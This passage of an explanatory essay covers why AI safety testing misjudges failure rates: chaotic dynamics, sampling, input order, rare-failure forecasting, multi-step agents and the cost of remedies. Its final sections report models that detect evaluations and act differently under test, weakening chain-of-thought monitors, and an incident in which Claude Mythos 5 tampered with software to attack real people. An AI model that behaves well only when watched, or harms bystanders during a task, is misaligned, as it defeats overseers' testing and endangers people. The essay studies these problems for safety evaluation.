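Jones argues that nobody could predict a large network's behavior over long chaotic runs, even with a full understanding of how the network works. In models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, the largest exponents without steering were 0.30 to 0.88 per step. At those rates, a difference of one millionth grows as large as the state itself in roughly 15 to 50 steps. A researcher who summarized the state by naming its most active features would leave out far more than a millionth of it, so even a perfect account of one forward pass wouldn't be enough to forecast the hundredth pass.

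But chaos prevents accurate forecasts only when they start from imprecise knowledge. A developer with an exact copy of the network, its starting state and its arithmetic can predict the result of a chaotic loop exactly by running the copy first, as long as no unknown inputs arrive along the way.

Many networks aren't chaotic. The network trained to produce a sine wave damps most small errors, as do most of the periodic loops, at least in precise arithmetic. Their behaviour can also be forecast from theory. At certain settings, a slight increase in steering makes a stable cycle disappear, but the loop stays close to the old cycle for a while before leaving it. Jones used the model's equations to calculate how many rounds the loop would take to leave, and finalised the forecasts before running the tests. In 42 of 48 cases, the forecast was within one round of the result.

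A chaotic network can still have predictable statistics, as the logistic map does. Terada and Toyoizumi (2024), in *Chaotic neural dynamics facilitate probabilistic computations through sampling*, trained a network to use chaos to sample the possible directions of an object. The network receives two noisy signals about the direction, comparable to sight and hearing, and picks one of five directions at each of 200 steps. Training rewards it when the share of steps spent on each direction matches the Bayesian posterior. If the posterior gives one direction 68% and another 29%, the network should pick the first at about 137 steps and the second at about 59.

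The largest exponent rose from negative to positive as the network learned this task, so training made the network chaotic. The trained network uses no random numbers. Slightly changing its starting state led to a drastically different sequence of picks, but the overall shares hardly changed. RIKEN (2024), the Japanese research institute where Toyoizumi works, quotes him as saying that the distribution "is robust and gives nearly optimal results, despite the chaos".

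Chaudhuri and Handebagh (2024), in *Harnessing and modulating chaos to sample from neural generative models*, used a chaotic network in place of the random numbers that normally drive an image generator. The generator learned to produce a stream of varied faces. Raising the network's gain from 4 to 8 made new faces appear faster, and lowering it to 2 made them appear more slowly, without any retraining. Chaos was therefore a source of variety that the researchers could control, although they couldn't have predicted the next face without running the network.

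Statistics are less useful to someone who needs to know a single outcome, such as which direction the network will pick at step 150. They may also depend on where a system starts. Jones proved that the Qwen2.5-0.5B loop has two stable cycles at one setting. One repeats "is it" and the other repeats "The existence" after a blank line. Neither cycle is chaotic, and small errors die out in both, but a forecaster who doesn't know the starting state can't tell which text the loop will repeat.

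## What the three sources mean for testing and control

Developers rarely know exactly what inputs a model will receive in use, so they test its safety on a limited set of cases and treat the results as a guide to the rest. Random sampling, input order and model size each make those results a less reliable guide. With random sampling, a single run shows only one of the answers a prompt can produce. If order matters, the model may respond differently when the same material is rearranged. And because nobody can tell from a large network's parts how it will handle an untested case, testers can't be sure they chose the right cases.

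### What 1,000 clean runs can rule out

If a model fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 0.3% and 1,000 runs, that chance is about 5%. Statisticians derive the rule of three from this formula: after n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) A model that passes 1,000 runs could therefore still produce the 3,000 failures in a million uses mentioned earlier. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level takes three million runs without a failure.

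The rule works only if the runs are independent and the test prompts resemble those used in practice. If a tester repeats one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed on a fully repeatable system, every output will be identical, so the runs count as only one.

Many safety tests give the model each prompt only once. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much that matters by sending 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 billion to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request under 20 combinations of temperature and seed, and another model judged whether it had refused, partly complied or complied. The verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.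 Larsen recommends one run per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. But one greedy run is enough only if the deployed model also uses greedy decoding.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that testing with greedy decoding hides failures. If a prompt has a probability q of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is harmful is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 1% and 16 samples, that is about 15%. A greedy test of the same prompt will record no risk if the most likely answer is safe.

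This argument is sound but limited, and the numbers supporting it are weak. The paper reports that a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer on 3% of prompts under greedy decoding, and at least one harmful answer in eight samples on 28%. Joshi and colleagues call these results simulations, so the results illustrate the argument but don't confirm it. The comparison also mixes two effects, because the sampled model gets eight chances to fail and the greedy model gets only one. If each sampled answer had a 4% chance of being harmful, barely above the greedy rate, eight samples would produce the same 28%. The 28% figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep pressing "regenerate", but not to a user who asks once.

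Larsen's measurements give no evidence that sampling makes the average answer more harmful. The models complied least often at a temperature of 1, in 3.0% of answers, though Larsen suspects that some of those answers were just less coherent.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A model that handles billions of requests a day will show behaviour that no test of practical size would catch by chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such behaviour from small samples. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it didn't do so when they first ran the query. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows.

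Jones and colleagues assume that, for the most dangerous queries, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, where p is the probability that a query succeeds. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% have a probability of at least 0.0001 and the single worst has a probability of 0.001. The corresponding values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 queries, reduce −ln p to 3.89, which is a probability of about 0.02. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore succeed about once in 50 attempts, 20 times as often as the worst query in the test. In practice, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores instead of using two points.

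The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a risk deserves attention, but with a forecast of 1%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

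The forecasts also assume that queries in actual use come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the kind of query changes, and they point out that attackers adapt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a single query. The tester builds an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers much more often, and then corrects for the difference. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely there as in the original. The estimate for the original is 100/500 divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would have had only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers often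 lack.

### Why more runs can't reveal the effect of order

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time under half of the possible input orders and 70% of the time under the rest. Its overall success rate is 80%. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and it has two parts:

- **Within orders:** the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the good orders and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under the bad ones, which averages 0.15.
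- **Between orders:** each order's success rate is 0.1 away from the average of 0.8, and 0.1² is 0.01.

A tester who runs the model repeatedly with one order averages out only the variation from random sampling. The measured success rate settles at 90% or 70%, depending on the order, rather than at the 80% average across orders, and the tester can't tell from the data that other orders would give a different rate. After 1,000 runs with a good order, the tester might report a success rate between 88% and 92% with 95% confidence, which would be correct for that order but too high for the model's use as a whole.

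If the tester picks m orders at random and runs each one r times, the variance of the average is 0.01/m + 0.15/(m × r). For the same 1,000 runs, the typical error (the square root of that variance) depends heavily on how the tester divides them:

| Orders | Runs per order | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |

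Order accounts for only a sixteenth of the total variance but causes nearly all of the error in the first row. Changing the order on every run requires no extra runs and gives the best estimate of the average. However, it doesn't show which orders are bad, because that takes several runs of each.

The same problem affects the rule of three. If a thousand runs under one order produce no failures, the rule puts the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for that order. If the order is chosen at random for each run, the limit applies to the average across orders, and 0.3% of the orders could still fail every time.

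### What the remedies cost

**Fixed seeds.** With a recorded seed and batch-invariant serving, a developer can replay a failure exactly. If a prompt fails once in 100 runs, the developer needs about 300 clean runs after a repair to be fairly sure that the failure rate has fallen, but only one if the failure can be replayed. Joshi and colleagues oppose determinism as a general goal but accept it for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

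Repeatable failures do as much harm on average as random ones. Suppose a million people ask the same medical question, and a model that samples its answers recommends a dangerous dose to 1% of them, or 10,000 people. With a single fixed seed, everyone gets the same answer, so the model recommends the dangerous dose to either nobody or all million. If the developer chose the seed at random, the expected number is still 10,000. Joshi and colleagues add that once an attacker finds a prompt that works on a deterministic system, it will work every time.

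Because outputs are sampled at random, testers need many runs to estimate a failure rate, and halving the estimate's typical error takes four times as many runs. This is practical for a failure rate of a few percent, but not for one of a few per million.

**Averaging over orders.** When the model is in service, a developer can also run each question with several orders and take the majority answer, provided the order carries no meaning. In the example above, if the question has two possible answers, the majority of five runs is right 94% of the time when each run uses a new random order. If all five runs use the same order, the majority is right 99% of the time for a good order and 84% for a bad one, or 91% on average. Voting over new orders therefore helps, but it takes five runs instead of one.

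Checking a model's outputs can catch failures from any source, because it doesn't require knowing why the model failed. Checks are easy to run and reliable when a program can do them, for example by running tests on code or substituting an answer into an equation. They are less reliable when another model has to judge writing. Larsen used two models as judges, which agreed on 89.1% of the answers both assessed.

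A check's false alarms can be a bigger problem than the computation needed to run it. Suppose a model fails 3,000 times in a million uses, and a check catches 95% of the failures but wrongly flags 1% of the good answers. The check cuts the failures that get through from 3,000 to 150, but it also flags 9,970 good answers, so more than three quarters of its alarms are false.

A second AI model often checks an agent by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) report that many of the properties that let such monitors catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

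### Tasks with a hundred steps

Small failure rates matter more when an agent has to get many steps right. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them succeed about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 90% of such tasks without an error, the agent could fail on only about one step in 950.

Steps are often not independent, and then the success rate per step does not determine the success rate per task. Suppose an agent does tasks of 100 steps each. If it misunderstands 1% of the tasks so badly that every step is wrong, and does the rest perfectly, 99% of its steps and 99% of its tasks succeed. If it instead gets exactly one step wrong in every task, 99% of its steps still succeed, but none of its tasks do.

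Agents can also repair their own mistakes. If an agent notices and corrects nine out of ten errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and it completes 90% of its 100-step tasks. An uncorrected error tends to spread, because later steps use the result of the step that went wrong. An agent that misreads a deadline in its third step may plan the next 50 around the wrong date. Testers who check each step separately, with correct inputs, won't see errors spread. They have to run whole tasks, which takes far more time per result.

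### Corrections without a mechanism

Testers can run a prompt more times and try more orders because they know what to vary. Knowing which new situations to try is much harder, and a model's opacity limits control most here. Suppose a developer finds that a model helps with dangerous requests and retrains it on 500 examples of refusals. The model then refuses all 500 requests. It may have learned to refuse when its help would do harm, or when the request contains a word such as "bomb". Both rules fit the examples, but the second fails on a dangerous request in innocent language. Interpretability can so far explain only some of a large model's answers, so the developer has to test new cases to find out which rule the model learned.

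Larsen's results show that a trained tendency to refuse can apply unevenly. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable, meaning that for each request, at least 16 of the 20 answers got the same verdict. Of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, and the model complied in 45.9% of its answers to them. Safety training may have failed to carry over to copyright, or the developers may never have firmly decided that such copying was harmful. The test results don't show which explanation is right, and each calls for a different correction.

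Developers can predict instability to some extent without knowing its cause. Larsen used features such as average word length and the number of sensitive terms to predict which requests would be unstable, with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use these predictions to decide where to test more, but not to repair the model.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects that someone is testing it, a fourth problem separate from size, sampling and order. AISI published its monitoring results on 2 December with a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator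 was reading its chain of thought.

If a model behaves differently on requests it classifies as tests, the rule of three no longer gives a reliable upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the requests it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests, and it correctly classifies 95% of test runs. It then has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 test runs. If it classifies every request in ordinary use as real, it will fail on average 10,000 times per million requests.

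A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong contributor cheema quotes a stricter measure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness affects behaviour, or whether it makes the model look better or worse.

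*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports evidence of the first effect. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features linked to suspicion of a test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some cases, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

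The second possibility arose during AISI's own testing in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

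Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this came from improved training or from awareness of the test. The improvement is more likely to carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, and may disappear there if it came from awareness. Repeating the same test won't show which explanation is right.
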